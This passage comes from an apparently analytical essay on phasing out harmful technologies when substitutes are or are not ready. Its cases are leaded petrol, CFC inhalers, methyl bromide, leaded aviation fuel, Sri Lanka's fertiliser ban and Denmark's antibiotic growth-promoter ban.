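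Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, an economic history of the American phase-out, give the simpler explanation that lead was cheap and people did not know the danger. Ignorance is hard to accept as an explanation for the companies, because scientists at Harvard, Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had warned them before the first deaths. It is more plausible for the public and later officials, who had little to go on except the industry's research. Knowledge of the alternatives also faded. Kovarik notes that an MIT researcher who began work on alcohol fuel in 1974 had never heard of the earlier work.

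### Could alcohol have replaced lead?

The companies were wrong to say that nothing else worked, but they had a better case on supply and price. In 1921 the United States made about 100 million gallons of industrial alcohol, while its motorists burned 8.3 billion gallons of fuel. Blending 20% alcohol into all of that fuel would have taken nearly 17 times as much alcohol as the country made. Kettering said that growing enough alcohol would use more than half of the country's farmland. Kovarik points out that Kettering assumed alcohol would replace petrol altogether, when a 20% blend would have needed only about 9% of the grain and sugar crops, and farmers had a surplus. There was therefore enough land for a blend, but the country still lacked the distilleries to make that much alcohol.

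Midgley put the cost of alcohol from straw and corn stalks at $2 a gallon. At that price, a gallon of 20% blend would have contained 40 cents' worth of alcohol, against a penny's worth of lead. The Ford Motor Company told Winslow about a synthetic German alcohol that cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon, but the factory made only 60,000 gallons a month. Alcohol also contains less energy than petrol, makes engines harder to start in the cold, and can separate from petrol if water gets into the tank, although engineers knew of additives that prevented this. Benzene was even scarcer than alcohol, and it later turned out to cause cancer.

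Midwestern farmers and chemists tried again to sell alcohol blends in the 1930s. The best known, Agrol, went on sale at 2,000 filling stations for the same price as leaded petrol, but it cost dealers an extra penny a gallon to handle. Dealers earned about four and a half cents a gallon on their own brands, so once the novelty wore off they moved Agrol to the last pump. The factory that made it closed in 1939. Its managers complained of sabotage by oil companies, so the extra handling cost may not fully explain Agrol's failure.

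The supply problem could be solved. During the Second World War, when the government needed alcohol for synthetic rubber and aviation fuel, American producers added more than 600 million gallons of yearly capacity. In Europe, alcohol blends lasted through the 1930s in countries that required them or taxed them lightly. In America in 1925, alcohol was a proven substitute, but nobody could yet supply enough of it at a competitive price, and no rule gave anyone a reason to solve that problem. According to Kovarik, better refining eventually raised the octane of ordinary petrol more than lead did.

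### The smog law and the catalytic converter

The Clean Air Act of 1970 made lead-free petrol necessary, although it was aimed at other pollutants. It required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. Carmakers fought the law, then looked for a way to comply. General Motors chose the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that uses platinum to turn these gases into less harmful ones. Lead ruins the platinum surface. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that lead would have to be removed from petrol.

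In 1974 the EPA issued rules requiring unleaded petrol in new cars with catalytic converters. Petrol retailers had to stock it, and carmakers had to fit a fuel inlet that accepted only the unleaded nozzle. The converters arrived with the 1975 model year. From then on, nearly every new car needed unleaded petrol, and demand for leaded fell as old cars were scrapped.

EPA's medical officers wanted a separate rule to protect health because they feared that lead would come back if somebody found a replacement for platinum. In December 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in their petrol in stages. The additive makers had already claimed, in a full-page *New York Times* advertisement, that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day. EPA estimated 30,000. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won in 1974, but lost on appeal in 1976, when the court held that the agency could act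 before anyone had proved harm. After further delays, the limits on refiners took effect in October 1979.

Newell and Rogers attribute the end of leaded petrol largely to the spread of cars with catalytic converters, which needed unleaded petrol. They report an estimate that the health rules on refiners produced about 36% of the fall in lead between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. With these rules in place as well, lead fell by 1981 to a level it would otherwise have reached around 1987. The rules therefore brought the end forward by several years, but demand for leaded petrol was already falling because of the converter.

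Unleaded petrol came to Europe through a similar coincidence. Britain had no plans for it in 1981, but a public campaign changed the government's mind in 1983, shortly before an election. European Community rules then barred member states from requiring it, and the Commission at first responded negatively. Meanwhile, Germans had become alarmed about dying forests, which they blamed partly on car exhausts, and their government realised that it would need catalytic converters, which lead damages. The two governments pushed through a directive in 1985 that brought in unleaded petrol. Nigel Haigh, who tells this story in Needleman and Gee's chapter, calls the timing pure chance and asks what would have happened if someone had invented a converter that tolerated lead.

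Health advice alone might have reduced the lead in petrol a good deal. West Germany cut its lead limit from the usual 0.6 grams a litre to 0.4 in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976, before it had any plans for catalytic converters. But petrol with 0.15 grams a litre is still leaded, and the German limit stayed there until damage to forests became an issue.

### How the United States removed the rest

| From | Limit for large American refiners |
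|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.8 grams a gallon, averaged over all petrol |
| October 1980 | 0.5 grams a gallon, averaged over all petrol |
| Late 1982 | 1.1 grams in each leaded gallon, with trading between refineries |
| July 1985 | 0.5 grams in each leaded gallon |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams in each leaded gallon |
| January 1996 | No leaded petrol for road vehicles |

The 1982 limit was numerically higher than the previous one, but it applied to each gallon of leaded petrol rather than to the average across all the petrol a refinery made. Under the old rule, a refinery whose output was half unleaded could put one gram of lead in each leaded gallon and still average 0.5. Once unleaded reached 80% of its output, it could put in 2.5 grams. EPA had chosen this method to encourage refiners to make unleaded petrol. By 1982 unleaded was well established, and the averaging mostly allowed refiners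 to keep more lead in the leaded petrol they still made.

The stricter rule was a surprise, because the Reagan administration had begun a review in 1981 that was widely expected to weaken the programme. According to Loeb's *Leading the Charge*, many refiners that had opposed lead regulation since the 1920s turned against the White House's plan to relax it. Newell and Rogers explain that some large refiners did so because they had already paid for equipment to make high-octane petrol without lead, while smaller competitors enjoyed exemptions. New evidence of the harm to health also made it harder for the government to relax the rules.

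Trading eased the conflict with the small refiners. One refinery could put 1.2 grams of lead in a gallon if it paid another to use only 1.0. In 1985 refiners could also bank credits by cutting lead early, and use them until the end of 1987. By mid-1987 the lead traded equalled more than half of all the lead in use. Newell and Rogers conclude that trading and banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

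Trading also gave fuel dealers a small new reason to add alcohol to petrol. Suppose a dealer bought 1,000 gallons of petrol with 1.1 grams of lead in each and stirred in 100 gallons of alcohol. The limit of 1.1 grams a gallon allowed 1,210 grams of lead in the mixture, which contained only 1,100 grams, so the dealer could sell the right to use the other 110. About 300 such blenders were reporting trades by the start of 1985, and twice as many a year later. At 2 to 5 cents a gram, the credits were worth only a few cents for each gallon of alcohol, so they were probably not the main reason to blend it.

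Most of the octane that replaced lead's came from changes inside the refinery. In the final cuts, isomerisation, which turns straight chains of carbon atoms into branched ones that resist knock, supplied about 40% of what lead had provided. Other refinery processes supplied most of another 30%. The remaining third came from additives, including MTBE, which later contaminated groundwater. Ethanol has a smaller part in this breakdown than in Sutton's account, which gives it the main credit. Newell and Kerr (2003), in *Policy Induced Technology Adoption*, followed American refineries from 1971 to 1995 and found that they adopted new equipment much as one would expect of firms responding to costs and rules. Newell and Rogers add that adoption rose strongly as the limits tightened. As with CFCs, regulation led firms to invest in substitutes, although here they were mostly installing known processes.

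In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, EPA's economists, Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), estimated that the cut to 0.1 grams would add $608 million to refining costs in 1986, in 1983 dollars, and less in later years. They calculated this by running a computer model of American refineries under the old and new limits and taking the difference. They put the benefits for 1986 at $7.8 billion. About $5.9 billion of this came from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, but EPA did not rely on that part because the studies behind it were so new. Without it, the benefits were still about three times the cost. Lead corrodes engines and exhausts, and the savings on vehicle maintenance, at $914 million, would have been enough on their own to cover the added refining costs.

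### Drivers who could have switched

Unleaded petrol saved motorists a lot on repairs, but many still bought leaded, even for cars that needed unleaded. An EPA survey in 1983 found leaded petrol in 15.5% of the vehicles designed for unleaded, and the true figure was probably higher, because owners could decline the test. This use of leaded petrol was one reason EPA (1985) expected the country to use 67% more lead in 1988 than it had forecast three years earlier.

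Leaded petrol lasted so long largely because it was cheaper at the pump. Unleaded cost less than two cents a gallon more to make, but filling stations charged about seven cents more for it. A driver who covered 10,000 miles at 20 miles a gallon would have paid $35 extra for unleaded and saved about $17 on maintenance, and neither amount included the damage that leaded petrol did to other people's children.

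Britain offers an imperfect test of what happens when a substitute is on sale but drivers have little reason to buy it. Unleaded petrol arrived there in June 1986, and Autocar's *Throwback Thursday 1989* puts its share of sales in 1988 at 0.4%. About two-thirds of cars and light vans could run on it, some after an adjustment that typically cost £10 to £20, but only 11% of filling stations sold it. If the owners of all those vehicles had bought unleaded whenever they happened to stop at a station that sold it, its share would have been about 7%, assuming those stations were of average size. Scarce pumps can therefore explain a share as low as 7%, but not one of 0.4%.

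The government responded by taxing unleaded less, initially by about 6p a gallon. Unleaded had reached almost 2% of sales by November 1988, which the head of the oil industry's trade association called disappointing after an investment of some £400 million. Autocar reckoned in January 1989 that, for most drivers, the cost of retuning would still cancel out the saving.

Germany gave unleaded petrol a tax advantage in 1984, required every filling station to sell it in 1985, and increased the tax advantage in 1986 until unleaded was the cheaper fuel. Unleaded's share then rose steadily, but Germany changed price and availability so close together that their effects cannot be separated. By 1995 unleaded had more than 80% of the market in Germany and five other northern European countries, but less than 30% in France, Greece and Portugal. Needleman and Gee's chapter cites a study by Löfgren and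 Hammar, who found that the two most important influences on the switch to unleaded were the higher price of leaded petrol and the spread of cars with converters.

### Old engines and the last countries

Removing lead also risked damaging some older cars. Lead had cushioned the metal seats on which an engine's valves close, and without it the softer seats in many engines built before 1971 could wear away under heavy loads. EPA left 0.1 grams in each gallon for this reason. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), a report for the US Congress, notes that tests had found these engines needed between 0.04 and 0.07 grams. The danger may have been smaller than this precaution suggests, since the US Army had switched trucks, motorcycles and generators to unleaded in the 1970s and found no detectable increase in valve trouble. Leaded road fuel made up only 0.6% of sales when the United States banned it in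 1996, and the ban still allowed leaded fuel for some uses, including farm machinery, racing cars and aircraft.

Japan was the first country to ban leaded petrol, in 1986, and the European Union followed in 2000. Elsewhere the change took longer. Refineries that lacked the equipment to make high-octane petrol without lead had to install it or buy other components. Small American refineries found this so expensive that the rules on lead helped drive many of them out of business. Countries that made the lead additive had another reason to delay. Britain had Europe's largest plant, and Haigh suggests this may explain the government's slow pace in the 1970s. Associated Octel, a British producer, kept playing down the danger into the 1980s.

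In 1996 the World Bank called for a worldwide phase-out, estimating that the health savings would be more than ten times the cost. It described the alternatives as commercially available and well understood. Yet in 2002 nearly every country in sub-Saharan Africa still used leaded petrol. Twenty-five of them had agreed on a phase-out plan in Dakar in 2001, and the United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign in 2002 through a partnership for cleaner fuels and vehicles. By 2006 the whole region had stopped using leaded road fuel, according to Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline*. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021.

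Africa's quick phase-out of leaded petrol is some evidence that substitutes matter, since by 2002 carmakers had been building engines for unleaded petrol for more than 25 years. But those engines and that fuel were just as available in 1996, when the World Bank made its recommendation, and most of the region did not switch until governments had agreed to act together.

The claim that having a substitute is sufficient for a phase-out fits this history badly. The local American bans of the 1920s failed although other remedies for knock were known, but alcohol was arguably too scarce and expensive then to count as ready. By 1985, filling stations in the United States had been selling unleaded petrol for a decade, and EPA was confident that refiners could meet the new limits with existing equipment, yet leaded petrol still made up 40% of sales. Engineers had known how to prevent knock without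 lead for about fifty years before a law on smog created a mass market for lead-free fuel, and removing the remaining lead took further rules.

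## What happened where no substitute was ready?

If a substitute is necessary for a phase-out, uses that lack one should last longer than uses that have one. Products as different as CFCs and leaded petrol are hard to compare directly, so a better test is to compare different uses of the same substance.

Refrigerators and asthma inhalers both depended on CFCs, and both switched mainly to HFC-134a. Refrigerator makers had switched by about the start of 1996, when developed countries ended CFC production for most purposes, but the last CFC inhalers disappeared only in 2016. Similarly, the United States stopped using lead additive in road fuel in 1996, but light aircraft still burn petrol that contains it.

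Both comparisons fit the view that a technology can't be phased out without a substitute. But governments also exempted the slower uses, so a company that made inhalers was under less pressure to find a substitute than one that made refrigerators. The exemptions, rather than the lack of a substitute, may therefore have caused some of the delay.

### How the Montreal Protocol grants exemptions

A government that wants an exemption nominates a specific use and tonnage. A committee of specialists checks whether alternatives exist, and the treaty's members then decide at their annual meeting. An exemption normally lasts one year, so the government must apply again to extend it.

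EPA's *Exemptions for Essential Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons for Metered-Dose Inhalers* sets out the test for whether a use of CFCs is essential. Society must need the use for health, safety or its basic functioning, and there must be no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Hairspray would fail this test even if no other propellant existed, because society does not need it for any of those purposes. Even for essential uses, companies may make new CFCs only if users have taken every economically feasible step to reduce use and emissions, and if existing or recycled stocks cannot meet the need.

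Halons, the fire-fighting chemicals, show how far users can cut back before they need a substitute. Andersen and colleagues report that 90% of halon emissions came from testing equipment and training people to use it. Specialists showed that both could be done without halon, and that water sprinklers could safely protect most rooms full of electronics. Governments then ended halon production in developed countries in 1994, two years before they ended production of any other ozone-depleting substance. Some uses still had no proven alternative, but the halon already in cylinders could supply them.

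The test for methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, is easier to pass. Growers need only show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that no technically and economically feasible alternative exists, not that society needs their crop.

### Asthma inhalers

A metered-dose inhaler is a small pressurised can. When the patient presses it, a valve releases a measured dose of medicine, and the propellant boils off and carries the medicine into the lungs. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)603* (1998) put world use at about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year for some 500 million inhalers, or roughly 20 grams each.

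UNEP's *2010 Report of the Medical Technical Options Committee* (2010), by the treaty's own medical experts, dates the first inhaler with an HFC propellant to 1994, in the United Kingdom. It contained salbutamol, a drug that quickly opens the airways. APCTT's *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs* (2016), a notice from a United Nations technology centre, therefore goes slightly too far in stating that CFC-free inhalers were not available in 1996 for the hundreds of millions of patients who relied on inhalers. But one product in one country could not serve everybody, and it did not help patients who needed a different drug.

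A substitute propellant existed, so the delay came at the later stages of readiness. Patients breathe the propellant in, unlike the fluid in a refrigerator, which stays sealed in a metal circuit. Companies had to reformulate each medicine, make sure the valve still gave the right dose, and then satisfy drug regulators in each country. Other medical sprays were easier to convert, and most manufacturers in developed countries had stopped using CFCs in them by about 1996.

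For 1999 the treaty's members exempted about 9,100 tonnes of CFCs, nearly all for the European Union (5,000 tonnes) and the United States (about 3,900), according to UNEP's *Annex VI*. The American allowance then fell to 1,820 tonnes in EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005), and to 1,002, 167 and 63 tonnes in EPA's rules for 2006, 2007 and 2009. These figures cover only newly made or imported CFCs. Companies also had stockpiles, so their use fell more slowly.

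By 2009 inhaler makers worldwide were using about 2,300 tonnes of CFCs, three-quarters of it in developing countries. An industry notice, *Succes for the replacement of CFCs by HFCs in pharmaceutical aerosols* (2015), puts the figure for 2013 at about 300 tonnes and lists 2015 as the last year of exemptions. Patients did not have to give anything up, since use of inhaled medicines doubled over the two decades.

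New products made this possible, but the treaty's members also kept narrowing the exemption. European governments listed, one by one, the drugs for which CFCs no longer counted as essential. Another decision, which UNEP quotes, required developed countries to submit plans for phasing out their CFC inhalers containing only salbutamol in time for the 2005 meetings. A country that missed the deadline would get no more CFCs for any inhaler.

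In poorer countries the remaining obstacle was price. HFC inhalers from multinational companies could cost more than locally made CFC ones, and poor patients could not afford them. This changed as manufacturers in developing countries brought out cheaper HFC versions. China's use of CFCs in inhalers was still growing by 15 to 30% a year around 2010, but the government planned to end it in 2016, the year UNEP announced the final phase-out of CFCs.

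An immediate ban on CFC inhalers in 1996 would have left many patients without treatment, so the exemption probably prevented a damaging failure in the phase-out. It is less clear whether the substitutes could have come sooner. The first HFC inhaler went on sale before the general ban took effect, which suggests companies did not expect the exemption to last.

### Methyl bromide

Growers inject methyl bromide into the soil before planting to kill fungi, worms and weeds. The treaty required developed countries to stop producing and importing it from 2005, and developing countries from 2015. Down To Earth (2004) reported that developed countries won extensions by arguing that the gas had no economically viable substitute. UNEP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) records what the treaty's members approved each year.

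| Year | All developed countries (tonnes) | United States | European Union | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 9,553 | 4,393 | 147 | 62 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 5,356 | 245 | 48 | 36 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2,055 | 0 | 29 | 19 |
| 2014 | 484 | 442 | 0 | 31 | 10 |
| 2017 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| 2023 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 5 |
| 2025 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The exemptions shrank almost to nothing, but at very different speeds. In 2009 the European Union had none, while the United States had 4,262 tonnes. A gap this wide suggests that the American exemption reflected more than a lack of substitutes, even though countries differ in soil, climate, pests and the alternative chemicals they allow.

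The figures for 2005 are similar. European growers used only 2,530 of the 4,393 tonnes they were allowed, and American growers used 7,170 of their 9,553. American companies held nearly 13,000 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the country's entire exemption for 2005. The rules allow new production only when existing stocks are insufficient, but UNEP's committee points out that stocks are private property and their owners might not release them to the growers who need them. The size of an exemption therefore reflects what a government asked for and what other governments were willing to accept, and is a poor measure of how badly users needed the chemical.

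Repeated review helped reduce the amounts. The committee took the last approved quantity as its starting point and could recommend less if it thought an alternative was feasible for part of the use. Governments had to submit a strategy for ending each use and report their remaining stocks. EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* shows that a round of applications in the United States took up to three years, so growers had to start applying for the next exemption long before they knew how well the current alternatives would work. With help from the treaty's fund and other donors, developing countries had replaced 91.5% of their controlled uses by their 2015 deadline.

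The last exemption for the soil fumigant methyl bromide went to a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. Nurseries sell young plants to many farms, so a disease in their soil can spread widely. Strawberry nurseries in other countries had found alternatives, but the island's government prohibited the other main fumigants because they might contaminate groundwater. Growing the plants without soil was possible but expensive and difficult to scale up. For years Canada asked for the same 5.261 tonnes, then cut its requests in steps to 2.85 tonnes for 2025. UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8* records Canada's commitment not to ask for any in 2026.

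Farmers may still be using some of the gas that isn't counted in these figures. UNEP's committee thinks unreported stocks could amount to about 1,000 tonnes. Argentina reported consumption for 2025 above its limit of zero, and had not yet explained it when the Ozone Secretariat published *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* in August 2026.

A much larger use of methyl bromide continues legally. Exporters and port authorities fumigate timber, grain and other cargo to keep pests from crossing borders, and the treaty permanently exempts this quarantine use. Governments do not have to justify it each year, and there is no tonnage limit. Quarantine use in 39 countries came to about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, half the amount developed countries had been allowed for critical uses in 2005. The contrast with critical uses suggests that a substitute is less likely to emerge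 when nobody has to keep proving that none exists. However, fumigating cargo is a different job from preparing a strawberry field, and an importing country may insist on methyl bromide.

### Leaded aviation petrol

Most light aircraft with piston engines burn a petrol called 100LL, for "100-octane low lead". About 175,000 such aircraft fly in the United States, and in 2023 they used some 180 million gallons. In July 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set out how it hopes to replace this fuel in its *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline*. It aims to phase out leaded fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska, where many communities have no other transport.

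Lead has survived in aviation because some engines need fuel that strongly resists knock. High-performance engines compress the fuel and air hard, and many use a turbocharger to force in more air, which makes them especially prone to knock at full power. A modern car detects knock and delays the spark to stop it, but most light aircraft have older ignition systems that cannot do this, and a pilot who has just taken off cannot safely cut the power. Less powerful engines can run on unleaded aviation fuel of 91 or 94 octane, or even some car petrol, but the octane of these fuels is too low for high-performance engines.

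In 2026 three companies or partnerships were offering or developing an unleaded fuel of about 100 octane.

| Fuel | Developer | Approval by summer 2026 | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| G100UL | General Aviation Modifications (GAMI) | All spark-ignition aeroplane engines and nearly all aeroplanes; helicopters pending | On sale at four airports |
| 100R | Swift Fuels | More than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 aircraft models | In use at several flight schools |
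| UL100 | LyondellBasell and VP Racing | Still in testing; approval expected in 2027 | Supplied for tests |

The FAA has concluded that a drop-in replacement for 100LL is "not feasible", partly because the fuel's official specification includes lead, so no unleaded fuel can meet it. Candidate fuels also fell short on performance. An industry research group had evaluated 279 experimental fuels before the FAA began its current programme in 2014. The programme then tried several more chemistries and found none that met the rest of the specification and suited every engine.

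For many aircraft owners, the lack of a drop-in unleaded fuel will mean little more than paperwork. Every aircraft will need a new label by the fuel tank, a handbook supplement and a logbook entry. Some aircraft may also need new pistons, different ignition timing, a system that injects fluid to prevent knock, or even a new engine, according to *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework*, by AOPA, the main American pilots' association. The FAA does not yet know how many aircraft will need such work or what it will cost.

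In *The Last Leaded Fuel, Part 2* (2026), Stathis Papaefstathiou, a pilot who writes a personal blog, blames the aviation industry rather than chemistry for the continued use of leaded fuel. The FAA approved the unleaded fuel G100UL in 2022, but four years later only four airports sold it. A Swedish company has sold unleaded aviation fuel since 1981. In 1995 the American engine maker Lycoming approved a version that could have served most of the fleet, but nobody sold it in the United States. Papaefstathiou argues that refiners were protecting a small but profitable product, that engine makers feared lawsuits, that pilots' groups put short-term fuel supply first, and that the industry insisted on waiting for one fuel that would suit every engine.

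The FAA's plan supports much of this. Around 3,200 American airports sell 100LL, and many have only one tank for aviation petrol, so they cannot try a new fuel without giving up the old one. Most fuel sellers' insurance covers the cost of the fuel but not the damage from an accident it might cause. GAMI obtained its approval with its own specification, but many distributors and manufacturers prefer one that the whole industry has reviewed, which GAMI is now seeking. GAMI has produced more than a million gallons of G100UL, but the American fleet uses a million gallons in about two days.

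A 2024 act of Congress also requires airports that sold leaded fuel in 2022 to keep selling it until the end of 2030, unless an approved replacement becomes available there first. Papaefstathiou writes that the replacement must suit every aircraft, including helicopters. The National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) describes a less strict requirement, a fuel that is approved for "nearly all" piston aircraft and meets an accepted standard. Under this wording too, an airport with one tank could not switch early to a lower-octane fuel, even if most of the aircraft based there could use it.

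But the technical problems are also real. In June 2024 the aircraft maker Cirrus warned that G100UL could degrade the sealant in its fuel tanks. A California mechanic reported that the fuel damaged paint and made some rubber seals swell, and GAMI recommends replacing those seals with ones made of another material. Investigators have had trouble separating the fuel's effects from those of age and workmanship. In 2023 the University of North Dakota also reported valve-seat wear in engines running on a lower-octane fuel, 94-octane unleaded, although Lycoming could not establish a single cause.

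FAA approval of G100UL meant that aircraft could legally use it. That kind of approval does not cover the pipes, tanks and trucks that carry fuel to the airport, so it did not show that the fuel was safe for all of them. An airport will therefore worry more about being sued when engineers disagree about what a fuel does to a tank.

Papaefstathiou's case is strongest for the less powerful aircraft. They have had a usable unleaded fuel for decades, so a missing substitute cannot explain why they still burn lead. For high-performance engines, a substitute nominally existed from 2022 but was still not ready in 2026, because few airports could sell it and some aircraft makers did not trust it. Treating all piston aircraft as one use made the phase-out date for all of them depend on the engines whose fuel was hardest to replace.

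The schedule is now tight. The FAA expects to finish approving and comparing the fuels in 2027, and then to allow time for experience with them in the market until mid-to-late 2028. That leaves little more than two years to alter the remaining aircraft and convert the airports. The supply chain outside Alaska already holds enough leaded fuel for 9 to 18 months, so refiners would have to wind down production well before the deadline. None of the developers supports mixing its fuel with another unleaded one, and if tests confirm that mixing is unsafe, a pilot might land at an airport that sells only a fuel incompatible with the one in the tank.

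The FAA has also not yet proposed the regulation it considers necessary to end the use of 100LL. Ryan (2026), in *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others*, notes that the agency has not defined how widely available unleaded fuel must be before 100LL can be withdrawn. The American market's only supplier of the lead additive could force the change, because it has indicated that it will eventually stop production.

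### Sri Lanka's ban on synthetic fertiliser

Sri Lanka tried to remove a product without waiting for a substitute or exempting the uses that needed it most. President Gotabaya Rajapaksa had promised in 2019 to move the country to organic farming over ten years. In May 2021 the government instead banned imports of synthetic fertilisers and pesticides with almost immediate effect. It cited the health of farmers and consumers, but it was also running out of foreign currency to pay for imports.

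Organic fertiliser can feed a crop, but farmers need much more of it than of synthetic fertiliser. Urea, the most common synthetic fertiliser, is 46% nitrogen, whereas compost typically contains 1 or 2% and releases it slowly. A hectare of rice that needs 100 kilograms of nitrogen can get it from about 220 kilograms of urea or from 5 to 10 tonnes of compost. Supplying three-quarters of a million hectares, roughly the area planted in Sri Lanka's main rice season, would take 4 to 8 million tonnes of compost. The country had nowhere near that much, nor the lorries and labour to transport and spread it. The government ordered organic fertiliser from China, but its quarantine officials found harmful bacteria in samples and refused the shipment.

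Farmers protested, and the government lifted the ban in November 2021, about seven months after it began. This was too late for the main rice crop, which farmers plant from about September. That harvest fell by more than a third, from 3.1 million tonnes a year earlier to about 1.9 million, according to official statistics. Tea production fell by about a sixth in 2022. The government had to import rice and compensate farmers, which used up some of the money it had hoped to save.

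The ban does not explain all of these losses. By 2022 Sri Lanka was in a severe economic crisis, fuel was scarce, and the war in Ukraine had pushed up world fertiliser prices. These problems probably did more harm to the second rice crop of 2022 and to the year's tea than to the main rice harvest, much of which had grown before the worst of them. The main harvest is therefore the best evidence of the ban's effect.

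Sri Lanka's experience supports the view that a phase-out needs a substitute, but it was an unusually harsh test. The government gave farmers almost no notice and made no early exception for rice, the staple food. A ten-year transition might have failed too, but it would have given farmers time to find out which crops could be grown with less.

### Denmark's ban on growth promoters

From the 1950s, farmers in many countries added small doses of antibiotics to the feed of healthy animals because it made them grow faster. By the 1990s, scientists feared this was breeding bacteria that antibiotics could no longer kill in people. Denmark banned one of these growth promoters, avoparcin, in 1995 and another, virginiamycin, in January 1998. Danish producers then gave up the rest voluntarily, for chickens and older pigs in 1998 and for newly weaned piglets by the end of 1999.

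No other feed additive did the same job as cheaply. Farmers instead changed how they kept animals. They weaned piglets later, adjusted the protein in their feed, cleaned pens between batches and improved ventilation. These changes were at most a not-in-kind substitute, and farmers worked out many of them after the ban.

An expert panel for the World Health Organization reviewed the results of the ban in 2002. Chickens needed very slightly more feed to reach the same weight, but savings on antibiotics covered the cost. Older pigs were hardly affected, while piglets suffered more diarrhoea and grew more slowly for a time. The panel estimated that the ban raised the cost of producing a pig by about 1%.

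Vets also prescribed more antibiotics to treat sick piglets, a use that remained legal. The growth promoters had evidently been preventing some disease as well as speeding up growth, and the prescribed antibiotics partly replaced them. Even with this increase, total antibiotic use in Danish farm animals in 2001 was 54% below its 1994 peak. Many farmers later added large doses of zinc oxide to piglet feed to prevent diarrhoea, until the European Union stopped this in 2022 because it harmed the environment.

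Resistance in animals fell sharply. On Danish farms, Frank Aarestrup and colleagues found that about 73% of samples of one chicken gut bacterium resisted avoparcin and related drugs in 1995, but 6% did in 2000. The benefit to human patients was harder to measure, partly because resistant infections were already rare among people in Denmark.

Pig farming did not decline in the longer run. In a later study, Aarestrup's group found that Danish farmers raised about 25 pigs per sow each year by the late 2000s, up from 21 in 1992, while using half as much antibiotic per kilogram of pig. This rules out any large, lasting harm to the industry, but it doesn't show that the ban helped, because better breeding would have raised productivity anyway.

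### Why the outcomes differed

Governments agreed to end the use of CFCs and methyl bromide before inhaler makers and many growers had an adequate replacement, and both phase-outs were nearly completed. These cases therefore contradict the claim that a substitute must be ready when a government commits to a phase-out. They fit better with the weaker claim that a substitute must exist by the time the last user stops. Inhalers fit that claim completely, and most methyl bromide users had found another treatment or growing method by the time their exemptions ended.

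Denmark is still a partial counterexample. Zinc and veterinary medicines partly replaced growth promoters, but farmers mostly adapted, and they could accept a small loss in the meantime because growth promoters had added only a little to output. A large part of a rice harvest depends on nitrogen fertiliser, so Sri Lankan farmers could not make up for its absence by farming more carefully. How much users lose when nothing does the technology's job therefore matters as much as whether a substitute exists.

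Exemptions can delay a phase-out that would otherwise probably be reversed. If Sri Lanka had exempted rice and tea and reduced the exempted amounts each year, its policy would have looked more like the one for methyl bromide, and the government might not have had to abandon it. The risk is that users will go on claiming they have no alternative. The treaty's members limited this risk by setting a tonnage for exempted uses and making governments justify it repeatedly. American aviation has a target date for ending the use of leaded fuel, but no shrinking annual limit and, so far, no regulation to enforce the date.

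## What counts as a substitute?

Anyone who grants or refuses an exemption has to judge whether an acceptable substitute exists, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about that. For example, most American light aircraft could legally burn the unleaded fuel G100UL by 2026, but few airports sold it. Chemical regulators have argued over such cases for decades, and their tests for a substitute are a good starting point for other technologies.

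### Asking what job the chemical does

When a government restricts a chemical, firms that use it tend to look for another with a similar structure, because it will probably work in the same process. The replacement may also be toxic in the same way. Tickner, Schifano and colleagues, in *Advancing Safer Alternatives Through Functional Substitution* (2015), recommend asking first what job the chemical does, an approach they call functional substitution. They describe the job at three levels: the chemical's own function, its end use in a product, and the service the product provides.

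Till receipts are an example. Manufacturers coated the paper with bisphenol A (BPA), which can act like the hormone oestrogen. BPA's chemical function is to pass protons to a dye, which then shows its colour. Bisphenol S (BPS) does the same, but Tickner and colleagues warn that its hormonal effects may be about as strong. The end use is a legible mark on paper, which a printer with ink can also make. The service is a record of the sale, which a shop can send by email.

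When regulators restricted chlorinated solvents, which small firms used to clean grease off metal parts, many firms switched to solvents that were about as toxic. A research institute in Massachusetts looked instead for any way of getting the grease off. It found that firms could clean with water or ultrasound, or cut the metal by a method that left nothing to clean.

A broader description of the job brings in more options but makes them harder to compare. Two solvents differ mainly in toxicity, price and cleaning power, whereas a new cutting method changes the machinery, the energy bill and the risk of injury. SETAC, a society of environmental scientists, cautions that such comparisons rarely reveal an outstanding solution the market had missed, and mostly show the trade-offs. Some users also have less choice than others. A company that makes food cans can only look for a BPA-free lining,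 but the food company that buys the cans can switch to other packaging.

### Which uses need a substitute at all?

In *The concept of essential use*, Cousins, Goldenman and colleagues (2019) start by asking whether society needs the job a chemical does. They studied PFAS, a group of more than 4,700 fluorinated chemicals that persist in the environment for a very long time. Many of them repel water and grease. The researchers sort the uses of PFAS into three categories, building on the Montreal Protocol's test for exemptions.

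| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential | Health, safety and the functioning of society do not depend on it | Ski wax, dental floss, water-repellent surf shorts |
| Substitutable | It matters, but an adequate alternative exists | Most fire-fighting foams for fuel fires, some water-resistant textiles |
| Essential | It matters, and there is no established alternative yet | Some medical devices, protective clothing for certain jobs |

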